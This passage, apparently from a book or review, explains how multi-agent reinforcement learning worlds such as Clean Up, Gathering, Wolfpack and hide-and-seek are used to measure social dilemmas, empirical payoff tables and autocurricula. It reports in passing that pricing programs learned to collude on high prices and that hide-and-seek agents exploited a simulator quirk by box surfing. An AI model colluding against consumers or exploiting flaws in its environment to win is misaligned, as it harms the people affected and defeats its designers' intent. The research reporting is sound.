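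The difference between events and joint strategies is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much behaviour the rule leaves open. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exactly one combination of choices produces each event. But many strategies can bring two wolves close to the prey at once, and the agents found two: meeting first and then hunting together, or finding the prey and waiting for the other wolf. Even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the table gives the payoff of only one round, so finding Tit for Tat's payoff against another strategy still takes a calculation or a tournament. The argument that the designer need not know the payoffs of joint strategies is stronger when more strategies lead to the rewarded event.

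A designer can favour a strategy through the choice of basic actions as well as through rewards. Hertz and colleagues call these actions the building blocks of more elaborate strategies. In some trading worlds, private property comes about because the simulator has no action for stealing. Clean Up has a cleaning beam because its designers expected cleaning to matter. They had to know that much about the strategies, but not how much reward any of them would yield.

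### Tuning the world until a dilemma appears

In practice, designers want to study a social dilemma, so they usually adjust growth rates and thresholds until their rules produce one. This seems to require the knowledge of payoffs that they were supposed not to need.

In the abstract games used in laboratories, a designer can guarantee the dilemma in advance. In the standard public goods game, each of n players starts with e tokens and contributes some number c of them. The experimenter multiplies the total contributions by M and divides the result equally:

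payoff = e − c + (M / n) × total contributions

Players face a dilemma whenever the multiplier M is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players, n. In a common version with four players and M = 1.6, each token contributed earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor.

Clean Up has no such simple condition, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that setting up a dilemma through the rules of such a world is not straightforward. They also had to set up the dilemma twice, because people and trained agents react at different speeds.

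| Setting | Version for agents | Version for people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that an apple regrows beside a clean river | 0.03 | 0.067 |
| Chance per step of new pollution | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Pollution level at which growth begins to slow | 0% | 30% |
| Pollution level at which growth stops | 32% | 60% |

The researchers took most of the agents' settings from earlier studies and chose the other settings so that people would face a similar dilemma. They then used the players' behaviour to check that the human version was a dilemma, and relied on an earlier analysis to establish this for the agents' version.

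This tuning uses only a little information about payoffs. To know that Clean Up is a dilemma, a researcher has to compare the average rewards of players who clean with those of players who only eat. The full table of payoffs for joint strategies is astronomically large, but the researcher needs only a few averages from it and gets them by running the simulator. The researcher does not need to know the payoffs from taking turns, dividing the river into territories, or cleaning only when somebody is watching.

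Tuning limits what the model can show. If designers adjust a world until agents gain by free-riding, that gain is not a discovery about societies. But before the experiment, the designers still don't know how the agents will deal with the temptation, or how the outcome will change when they vary a setting they did not use for tuning, such as whether players can recognise one another.

### What trial and error can miss

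The third premise is that agents can learn from sampled rewards alone. These rewards are enough for an agent to improve, but they do not guarantee that it will find the best strategy or that a group will reach an equilibrium.

Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a game in which the players have no conflict of interest at all. Both receive the number in the cell:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
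|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A single controller choosing for both players would pick A and A, for 10 each. Independent learners miss this outcome because their partners act at random at first, which is also why they can miss the better equilibrium in Stag Hunt. Against a random partner, A earns an average of (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or −3.33, while B earns −4.67 and C earns 1.33. Both learners drift towards C and end up with 4 each, the worst of the three equilibria in which both players make the same choice. Researchers have devised learning rules that help, for example by raising an agent's estimates faster than they lower them, so that one good result outweighs several bad ones. These rules are not guaranteed to work in general, and a modeller who uses one is assuming that people are optimistic in the same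 way.

Larger and newer learners can fail in the same way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents learned while playing a repeated Stag Hunt. In 90% of the ordinary runs, both ended up hunting hare, the poorer equilibrium, and the average reward was 1.30 per step. When one agent was a "shaper", which learns to influence how the other learns, both consistently came to hunt stag and earned about 3.96. The rewards allowed both outcomes, and which one the agents reached depended on how they learned.

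Garrido-Merchán points to theorems showing that "uncoupled" learners, whose adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, cannot be relied on to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. An agent that learns only from its own rewards is uncoupled. Learning this way spares the designer from writing the payoff table, but it also means there is no general guarantee about where the agents end up.

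The argument still holds because agents can improve without a payoff table, and it doesn't require them to reach an optimum. But we can't assume that agents will find every available strategy. Hughes and colleagues say only that agents may *potentially* discover strategies unknown to the designer, and their own experiment shows why the caution is necessary. Groups in Clean Up could share the work by taking turns or by dividing the river into territories, and both people and agents mostly took turns. Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to learn. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarce unless somebody else goes to clean, and this happens regularly enough for a player to notice. Territories are harder to discover because untrained agents move at random and seldom stay within a small patch. It is rarer still for five agents to stay within five separate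 patches, so they hardly ever have the experience that would teach them to divide the river.

Schelling used the term *focal point* for an equilibrium that people settle on because it stands out. Game theorists have found the idea hard to formalise, since standing out is not part of a game's payoffs. Hughes and colleagues propose one definition based on learning, in which the focal point for a given population of learners is the equilibrium they learn most easily. The limits of trial and error are then part of what is being modelled. The proposal is only as good as the resemblance between the agents' exploration and people's, however, and Hughes and colleagues note that people do not start by moving at random. They suspect that people, unlike the agents, miss territories because other video games have taught them to explore the whole map.

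If the agents in a simulation never divide up the river, territories may bring low rewards there, or the agents may never have tried them. A researcher cannot tell which from the rewards recorded during training. To find out, the researcher has to create territorial agents deliberately, run them in the simulation and measure their rewards.

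## Measuring afterwards what game the agents are playing

A designer who rewards agents for collecting apples still has to find out how much reward they get from fighting over the apples or sharing them. The rewards recorded during training are a poor measure of this, because they depend on which partners an agent happened to meet and on policies that kept changing. Researchers therefore run a second experiment, in which they take policies already learned, choose which policies play each other, and average the rewards. The resulting table or graph shows whether the world contains a social dilemma and, if so, which kind.

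### Sorting policies and filling in the table

Leibo and colleagues call a Markov game a *sequential social dilemma* if its measured payoffs have the structure of a social dilemma. Their definition uses the game and two non-overlapping sets of policies, one counted as cooperating and the other as defecting. One policy is chosen from each set and paired with itself and with the other, from a given starting state. These pairings give the R, P, S and T of a matrix game, except that each payoff is an expected discounted total of event rewards. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting states, these four payoffs meet the conditions for a matrix game to be a social dilemma, including greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

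The two sets of policies are part of the definition, so the same simulator can be a dilemma for one choice of sets and not for another. Choosing them is awkward because behaviour over 1,000 steps varies by degree. Leibo and colleagues pick a measure, such as aggressiveness, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

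In practice, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They train agents in several versions of the world, some of which make cooperation more attractive than others.
2. They measure the agents' behaviour and pick out a cooperating and a defecting group.
3. They draw policies from the two groups and let them play an episode in the version of the world they want to study.
4. They enter each player's reward in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, and repeat until the averages settle.
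5. They check the inequalities.

The finished table is an *empirical payoff matrix*. The third step has to put policies into worlds other than the ones they learned in. If apples are plentiful, no agent learns to attack, so the rewards from training in that world cannot show what an attacker would have earned.

### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues first applied this procedure to Gathering, the two-player game in which eating an apple gives a reward of 1 and tagging a rival with the beam gives none. They varied how long an eaten apple takes to reappear and how long a tagged player stays out of the game. Each agent used a network to estimate the discounted return from each of its eight actions. Agents chose actions at random at first, and by the end of training they picked the action with the highest estimate about nine times out of ten.

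Aggressiveness was the number of beam shots divided by the time both players were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or tagged players stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in an agent's rate of fire were nearly always increases. If apples came back faster than one agent could pick them, even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack, since removing the rival would not have brought them more apples.

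For the payoff tables, the researchers took their cooperators from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defectors from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. They then estimated a table for each combination of apple supply and removal length. Some combinations were not dilemmas, but most of those that were turned out to be Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take every apple. The fear arose because two aggressive players usually tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does. The designers had not written either motive into the reward rule.

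### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two learning agents play wolves that chase a prey animal, and each receives a larger reward for a capture if both are nearby. Leibo and colleagues explain the bonus by supposing that a lone wolf cannot keep scavengers away from the carcass. They varied the size of the bonus and the distance that counts as nearby, and measured cooperation as the average number of wolves present at a capture. The wolves hunted together more when either the bonus or the distance was larger.

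This result is less surprising than the one from Gathering, because the reward rule already favours captures with both wolves present. But the payoff tables were more varied. The researchers used wolves trained with high bonuses and large distances as cooperators, and wolves trained with low bonuses and small distances as defectors. They found Chicken, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma at different settings of the same simulator.

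### The same table, opposite effects

Both worlds can therefore produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, and someone with only the tables would model them the same way. Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents but not the worlds. Defecting means attacking in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
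| Larger store of recent experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

Leibo and colleagues explain the last row by which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, a peaceful apple-picker can almost ignore the other player, but an attacker must track and hit a moving target, which a larger network does better. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, but cooperating requires attention to where the partner is. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that the larger networks in Gathering were more aggressive at every level of scarcity.

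A payoff table cannot show this difference because each of its four cells contains only the reward of a policy that some agent has already learned, not how much experience or how large a network it took to learn that policy. Subtracting a penalty for the difficulty of learning to aim would defeat the table's purpose. The penalty would differ from one network to another, and an analyst could find it only by training the networks, which the table was supposed to make unnecessary.

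The argument for using these worlds depends heavily on this result. Leibo and colleagues accept that realism alone doesn't make a model better, and that a matrix game would be preferable if it led to the same conclusions. The effect of network size is their main example of a different conclusion, but they compared only two sizes in two games. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by making the beam easier to aim.

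### Schelling diagrams

With five players who each either cooperate or defect, there are 32 combinations. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, and ten average payoffs are enough to describe the game. Five are for a cooperator in groups with one to five cooperators, and five are for a defector in groups with none to four. A Schelling diagram plots these as two lines. Thomas Schelling introduced such diagrams in a 1973 article on choices like whether to wear a hockey helmet, where each person's best option depends on how many others choose it.

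Let C(k) be the average payoff to a cooperator when k of the *other* players cooperate, and D(k) the payoff to a defector in the same position. A group of N players faces a social dilemma if:

- C(N − 1) > D(0), so that everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so that cooperating in company beats cooperating alone.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or when k is large (greed), or both.

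For two players, C(1), D(0), C(0) and D(1) are R, P, S and T. The condition 2R > T + S has no counterpart here. At any k, the gap between the two lines is what a player gains or loses by defecting while the others do not change their behaviour.

Hughes and colleagues drew this diagram for people who played Clean Up. Their 24 groups of five played 14 episodes each. The researchers classed a player as a cooperator in an episode if the player had cleaned on at least 76 of its 2,000 steps. The four ends of the two lines, in apples eaten per player, were:

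| | No other player cooperates | All four others cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 150 | 372 |
| **Player defects** | 110 | 466 |

The first two conditions hold, since 372 is more than 110 and more than 150. The greed condition also holds, because a player whose companions all clean gets 466 apples by free-riding and 372 by cleaning. The fear condition does not hold, because a player whose companions all free-ride gets 150 apples by cleaning and only 110 by free-riding. This is presumably because someone has to clean for the orchard to keep growing.

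Greed without fear is the pattern of Chicken. If these averages were the true payoffs and players could only choose between the two kinds of behaviour, some mixture of cooperators and defectors would be an equilibrium, but a group made up entirely of either would not. In a group of five defectors, one would gain by switching to cooperation. Others would follow for as long as switching paid, but the last defector would not, because it earns more than it would by cleaning. Switching would therefore stop at between one and four cooperators, when nobody could gain by changing behaviour.

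Hertz and colleagues describe the game differently, as a close mirror of situations with both greed and the fear of being exploited. But a 2018 analysis of learning agents, which Hughes and colleagues reproduce, found greed and not fear, as did a later test of the SocialJax version. The disagreement may come from two meanings of "exploited". Someone who cleans for four free riders may well end up with fewer apples than they do, and resent it, but fear in the technical sense requires that the cleaner would be better off stopping.

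### How much the version of the world matters

Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for all nine worlds in SocialJax. In Clean Up, they found greed, but at least three cooperators had to clean before any apples grew. A lone cleaner therefore gains nothing, so a group of selfish players could get stuck with no cleaners, as the selfish agents there did. In the version people played, a lone cleaner does gain, perhaps partly because each episode began with a clean river and a full orchard, and the river tolerated more pollution.

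In the Commons Harvest worlds, the motive to defect was fear. An agent did best by holding back if everyone else did, but preferred to grab apples once some of the others did. On the open map, a single defector could ruin the harvest for everyone. On the map with two rooms, it took more than one, because a defector that had stripped one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

In one of the nine worlds, Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents walk about collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two agents meet, a Prisoner's Dilemma table determines their rewards from what they have collected. The table contains both greed and fear, but the measured diagram showed mainly greed. The table gives the payoff of one encounter, whereas a policy's payoff also depends on which tokens the agent gathers and whom it meets, so even a designer who starts from a known matrix game has to measure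 the game that results.

For OpenSocialJax, where the players are language models, Guo and colleagues again used Schelling diagrams to check that both games are dilemmas. They also put five different models into one team. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that others had stopped cleaning and carried on by itself. One cleaner could keep the apples growing for the whole team, but Claude earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In the harvesting game, where one player's restraint could not save the orchard, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow. It explained in its notes that other players took most of the apples it left. Each game had only three sampled sets of rules, so this is more an illustration than a test.

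### Two slopes with opposite signs

Hughes and colleagues also fitted two straight lines to the human data. Within groups, each step a player spent cleaning above the group's average was associated with 0.97 fewer apples relative to the other members. Across groups, each extra step in the average amount of cleaning was associated with 3.69 more apples per player. They take the opposite signs as evidence of a social dilemma, since the standard public goods game produces the same pattern.

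The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. In the standard game, everyone receives an equal share of the pot, so a player who contributes one token more than the average always finishes one token behind the average. This is true even when the multiplier M is larger than the number of players. Each token then returns more than one token to the player who contributed it, so there is no dilemma, but the two slopes still have opposite signs.

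A selfish player considers only the effect on its own total. If the two slopes measured cause and effect, five more steps of cleaning by one member of a group of five would raise the group's average by one step, adding 3.69 apples to every player's total. The cleaner would also move four steps further above the average, which would reduce its total by 4 × 0.97 = 3.88 apples. Its net loss would be about 0.2 apples, while each of the others would gain about 4.7. On average, then, a player would have almost no incentive to stop cleaning. This is compatible with the Schelling diagram, where a player does better by cleaning if nobody else cleans and by free-riding if everybody else cleans, but the slopes alone would not establish that anyone has a reason to free-ride.

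### What the analyst decides

The Schelling diagram has weaknesses too, and one is the cut-off of 76 steps. Hughes and colleagues set it with the Jenks method, a standard procedure that divides numbers into classes so that values are as similar as possible within each class and the classes are as far apart as possible. But the method uses only how much people cleaned, not what they earned, and it would produce a dividing line even if cleaning varied smoothly. The cut-off is close to the average of about 73 cleaning steps per episode, and someone who cleaned on 75 steps counts as a defector, just like someone who never cleaned. The 110 apples in the table are therefore not what people get when nobody cleans at all.

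The human data are also observational. Nobody told participants to clean or to free-ride, so groups with five cooperators may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as skill with the controls. People cleaned more in episodes where the others could recognise them than in anonymous ones. Fully cooperative groups therefore probably came more often from the non-anonymous episodes, and being recognisable may have affected their harvests in ways other than through cleaning. The same 120 people also supplied all 336 episodes, but the significance tests treat the episodes as independent. These problems are unlikely to account for the largest gaps, such as the one between 372 and 110, but they cast more doubt on the gap of 40 apples that rules out fear.

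Hughes and colleagues also counted apples and left out fines, because players use fines to take away what free riders gain. The diagram therefore shows only the incentives from the river and the orchard. A player deciding whether to free-ride also had to consider whether the others would fine it.

With artificial agents, researchers can assign the roles, which removes the problem of self-selection but requires them to define cooperation. The 2018 analysis took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share in the group's reward. In SocialJax, the cooperators were trained on the group's total reward and the defectors on individual reward. In the game Coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player, *Fairness over Equality* forbids cooperators to take such coins. It also draws separate lines for agents with different rewards or abilities, because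 a single average could hide a type of agent that has no reason to defect. These definitions of cooperation are all sensible, but each produces different policies, and the diagram describes the incentives among those policies only.

This does not solve the problem raised at the end of the previous section. A diagram with two lines, one for free-riding and one for unconditional cleaning, leaves out players who divide the river into territories or who clean only as long as others do. If such a policy earned more than either, the dilemma in the diagram would still hold among the policies the researchers had sampled, but anyone who knew the better policy could avoid it.

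### Adding the strategies that are missing

Leibo and colleagues took their method from *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, which researchers had developed for auctions and markets since about 2000. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) explain in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that the core idea is to estimate a game from data produced by an agent-based simulation. They see this as a remedy for a weakness of agent-based modelling, which is that a modeller who may choose any behaviour can produce almost any outcome. Game theory narrows the outcomes to those that would persist if the agents acted in their own interests.

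In one example from Wellman and colleagues, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. Each bidder offers less than a good is worth to it, using a factor of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Since the bidders are interchangeable, there are ten distinct combinations, each of which was simulated 10,000 times. If all three use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches alone to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so no bidder gains by switching. The most a player could gain by switching is called its *regret*, which is zero here.

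That conclusion covers only the strategies in the table. When Wellman and colleagues simulated a fourth factor, 0.4, a lone bidder using it earned 50.5, so the equilibrium still held. But 0.3 is the lowest factor they tried, and 0.2 might do better. Adding strategies also quickly increases the number of groups to simulate. Five interchangeable players with two strategies form six kinds of group, which is why a Schelling diagram is practical, but with ten strategies they form 2,002.

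*Policy-Space Response Oracles*, a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses reinforcement learning to decide which strategies to add. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) set out the steps in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*:

1. Start with a few policies for each player and estimate the payoff table.
2. Solve the table, for example by finding a Nash equilibrium, which may be a random mixture of policies.
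3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from that solution.
4. Add the new policies, simulate the missing cells and return to the second step.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the table begins with only rock, the learner finds paper. In the enlarged table, both players choose paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can improve on it. In their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) say the approach is appealing because it concentrates on a sufficient subset of strategies when the full set is too large to analyse.

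When the learner can no longer find a profitable new policy, that is evidence of an equilibrium, but its strength depends on how well the learner can find such policies. If trial and error rarely discovers territories in Clean Up, this search may miss them too. Smith and colleagues guard against part of the problem by also measuring regret against policies from separate runs, because a run that found few strategies provides few ways to improve on its own solution. The method searches for stable strategies, so it is less suited to an agent-based modeller who wants to know where ordinary learners end up, stable or not.

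Recent work applies these ideas beyond grid worlds. *Game of Phones* (2026) estimates a payoff matrix from simulated telephone conversations between a scammer and a "baiter", because the payoff of a pair of tactics isn't known before the conversation takes place. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate human-readable policies. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) uses a language model to help construct the game itself. It warns that the model might reduce the use of a common resource to "high" or "low" when the designer would prefer a continuous scale, which is the cut-off problem again, with the language model choosing the categories.

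In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) use this kind of analysis to ask whether a firm would choose a pricing program that had learned to keep prices high if it did not know which program its competitor would use. Earlier experiments had found that programs can learn to do this without any agreement between them, in one case after about 1.5 million rounds of learning together. The researchers sorted trained policies by how well they cooperated with their training partner and how they fared against an opponent trained to exploit them. They then combined the policies with different rules for adapting during play and estimated payoff tables for the combinations. When both firms had the same costs, every type of algorithm they tested had at least one equilibrium with collusion. When costs differed, collusion fell substantially, although earlier experiments that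 gave both firms the same algorithm and settings had found that it persisted. The programs in those experiments had learned to collude, but with unequal costs a firm free to choose its program would often have had reason to pick a different one.

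## Autocurricula: how learning agents set each other new problems

A payoff table describes the agents' policies at the time they are measured. As the agents keep learning, a change in one agent's behaviour can change the best reply for the others. This is mostly a nuisance for engineers, but Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that it is also useful, because it keeps giving the agents something new to learn.

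They illustrate this with a one-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player answers each black stone with a white one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. Almost all of the added difficulty comes from the opponent.

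Leibo and colleagues use *challenge* to mean any change in how well a policy does compared with the alternatives, and *curriculum* to mean a sequence of challenges. In an *autocurriculum*, the learners produce the sequence themselves as they adapt to one another.

Ordinary curricula and exploration bonuses are two other common ways to keep an agent learning. In an ordinary curriculum, a researcher has to think of tasks and arrange them from easy to hard. An exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward for reaching situations the agent has seldom seen, whether or not they are useful to it. An autocurriculum requires neither, because the other agents keep changing what it takes to earn the designer's fixed event rewards.

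### Exploring without a reason to explore

Suppose an agent can gather 10 apples a day in a near orchard and 6 in a far one. Once it knows this, it goes to the near orchard every day. Then a rival learns to raid the near orchard, and the agent's harvest there drops to 4. The agent now expects more apples in the far orchard, so it goes there and meets situations it would otherwise never have seen. Leibo and colleagues call this *exploration by exploitation*. The agent explores without giving up expected reward, unlike in the usual trade-off between exploration and exploitation. It still needs ordinary trial and error to get some idea of what the far orchard yields and to learn what to do there.

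Leibo and colleagues also separate a strategic choice, such as whether to attack or share, from its *implementation*, the sequence of steps, turns and shots that carries it out. A matrix game contains only the choice, but an agent in a simulated world has to learn both. When a rival changes strategy, differences in implementation that didn't matter before can start to matter. If nobody ever attacks, for example, all ways of dodging are equally good. Once a rival starts to attack, some ways of dodging earn more than others, and an agent that had settled into a passable habit may find a better one. They suggest that innovations come about this way.

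Their paper calls itself a manifesto. It draws its examples from biology, history and game-playing programs, and reports no experiment of its own.

### Challenges from rivals and challenges inside a group

A challenge is *exogenous* if it comes from outside the individual or group being studied, and *endogenous* if it comes from competition among the parts of the group. A fishing village faces an exogenous challenge when a neighbouring village buys faster boats, and an endogenous one when its own members catch too many fish. An individual agent in a simulator has no competing parts, so all its challenges are exogenous.

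Endogenous challenges can form a sequence too. The village might stop the overfishing by fining those who take too much, but then somebody has to keep watch and impose the fines, and each villager would rather leave that to the others. Clean Up has a small version of this problem, since a player loses 1 point of reward for fining another. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one social dilemma generally creates another one level up. They discuss models in which the sequence ends, for instance because watching for offenders takes little effort, and reply that these models leave out real burdens. They have not proved their claim, and they list a formal version of it as an open question.

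Nearly all the experiments that demonstrate an autocurriculum involve rivals, with two sides whose interests are opposed.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known of these experiments, in which the AI company OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with realistic physics. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab an object in front of them and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

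A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives the hide-and-seek reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. The reward rule is short:

- At each later step, hiders get +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite.
- An agent that goes too far outside the play area, a square 18 metres across, gets −10.

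The agents earned no reward for touching, moving or locking an object. They all used one shared network, so the network learned by playing against itself. Baker and colleagues found that the agents went through six stages.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | About 25 million |
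| Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later (no figure given) |

According to the paper, the first forts appeared after 25 million episodes, ramp use after another 75 million and ramp defence after 10 million more.

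This sequence fits the definition of an autocurriculum. While hiders only ran away, ramps were of little use to seekers. Ramps became useful once hiders built forts, and the seekers' use of them then gave hiders a reason to lock them up. The reward rule stayed the same throughout. Hiders also needed teamwork, because they had only 96 steps to prepare. Teams of two and three hiders defending against box surfing locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider did.

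The hiders' reward continued to fall after surf defence appeared. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time to lock everything. Someone who looked only at the reward curve could have missed this sixth stage, so the researchers also tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

OpenAI's researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. OpenAI acknowledged on its website that the team did not know the environment supported some of the strategies. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing and forts but not box surfing. Surfing works because an agent's movement action pushes it along even when it isn't touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and holds it takes the box with it. It is debatable whether this is a discovery or a fault in the simulator.

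### How much the sequence depends on the set-up

Baker and colleagues separately tested how the amount of computing affects the sequence. With their standard settings, the agents took 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach ramp defence. The figure of 110 million episodes in the account of the stages is a sum of rounded numbers, and Baker and colleagues do not explain the difference. By the time box surfing appeared, the agents had played about 91 billion steps, nearly 40 times as many as the whole population in the Clean Up experiment.

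The *batch size*, the amount of experience the training program averages over before each adjustment of the network, made a large difference. The standard batch held 64,000 stretches of play, each ten steps long. Agents trained with larger batches reached ramp defence in less time, and those trained with batches of 32,000 needed only slightly more episodes. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, agents did not reach ramp defence within the episodes allowed. Agents also did not progress beyond ramp use if the critic could see only what the agent saw instead of the whole world.

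Neither setting corresponds to anything in a society of hiders and seekers. Under the same rules, a researcher who chose a batch of 16,000 might have reported that seekers win once they discover ramps, or that ramps never matter. This is a serious weakness for agent-based modelling, because the last stage observed may be where the contest ends or only where this learner stops finding new strategies.

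The variety of worlds in training mattered too. Baker and colleagues removed it step by step and counted the stages:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | 2 |

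Starting positions were random in all these versions. Fixing them too in the last version also gave two stages. Random walls mattered most, since even one hider and one seeker with seven boxes of fixed shapes reached all six stages as long as the walls varied. In two of the versions without walls, the lone hider ran away and used boxes as movable shields instead of building a fort, probably because a hider can close off a corner or a doorway with one or two boxes but has to build every side of a shelter in the open. If so, the map made the later stages possible by making the second one easy enough to discover by chance.

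The researchers supplied lockable boxes, ramps, a preparation period and walls to build against, all of which favoured these strategies, although they had not written the strategies into the reward. Changing the minimum number of long boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could drastically increase the experience agents needed to learn the strategies.

Designers can still be wrong about what agents will learn. In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets around the middle of a room, rewarded seekers for eating them and gave hiders the opposite reward. They hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion steps, the hiders had instead learned to push the seekers, who could not move during the preparation period, into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed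 at a distance, then quickly grabbed a box to build the trap.

### Competition compared with exploration bonuses

Could the agents have learned to use the boxes without any opponents, if the researchers had simply paid them to try new things? Baker and colleagues tested this with a bonus that shrinks with the number of times N an agent has reached a state:

bonus = 0.1 / √N

The first visit to a state earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. The result depended on what counted as a state. When a state included only the positions of the boxes, a single agent learned to move about and shift boxes a lot. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and speed, or used everything that hide-and-seek agents observe, agents moved less and moved the boxes far less. With so many details, almost every moment counts as new, so an agent has little need to push boxes to find new states. A more elaborate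 bonus designed for such cases did only slightly better.

An exploration bonus therefore works here only if the designer knows that the positions of the boxes matter, a hint that competition did not require. The comparison is rough, because it measures how far things moved and not whether the movement achieved anything. OpenAI also reports that the bonus-driven agents moved objects without apparent direction, which is a judgement from watching them.

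### What the hiders could do elsewhere

To check whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents to handle objects, Baker and colleagues devised five other tasks in the same world, where that skill should help. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents trained on an exploration bonus and with untrained ones.

| Test | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|
| Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both others |
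| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Watch boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the agents trained on a bonus |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final result as untrained agents, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most telling, because these agents had built shelters over hundreds of millions of episodes and still had no advantage in building one for a different purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's skills were too closely tied to the game, so further training could reuse its learned perception but not its learned behaviour. They also tested agents from each of the six stages, and those from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first at returning to the start. Skill with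 objects did not rise from stage to stage, and the ability to count hidden boxes was best in the first stage and then disappeared.

This is evidence against saying that the agents learned "tool use" in the general sense that people and crows have, though it doesn't undermine the claim that they solved a series of new problems in hide-and-seek.

### When the sequence goes round in circles

Baker and colleagues think the hide-and-seek world is unlikely to produce a seventh stage. In other games, agents can cycle through the same strategies forever without making progress, which Leibo and colleagues describe as an autocurriculum endlessly chasing its own tail. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by always training against the latest version of itself. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same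 as the first and loses to the second.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, work out which games have this problem. They consider games for two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options. Let φ(v, w) be the advantage of agent v over agent w, for example the probability that v wins minus one half. They define two pure types:

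- In a *transitive* game, each agent has a rating f, and φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). A better agent is better against everyone.
- In a *cyclic* game, each agent's average advantage over all possible opponents is 0. Any win against some opponents comes with losses to others.

They prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive and a cyclic game. The split is easy to do by hand for a small group of agents. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C are evenly matched. The advantages are 0.3, 0.3 and 0. An agent's rating is its average advantage over the group, counting 0 for playing itself. This gives 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

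| Pairing | Advantage | Explained by ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C against A | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

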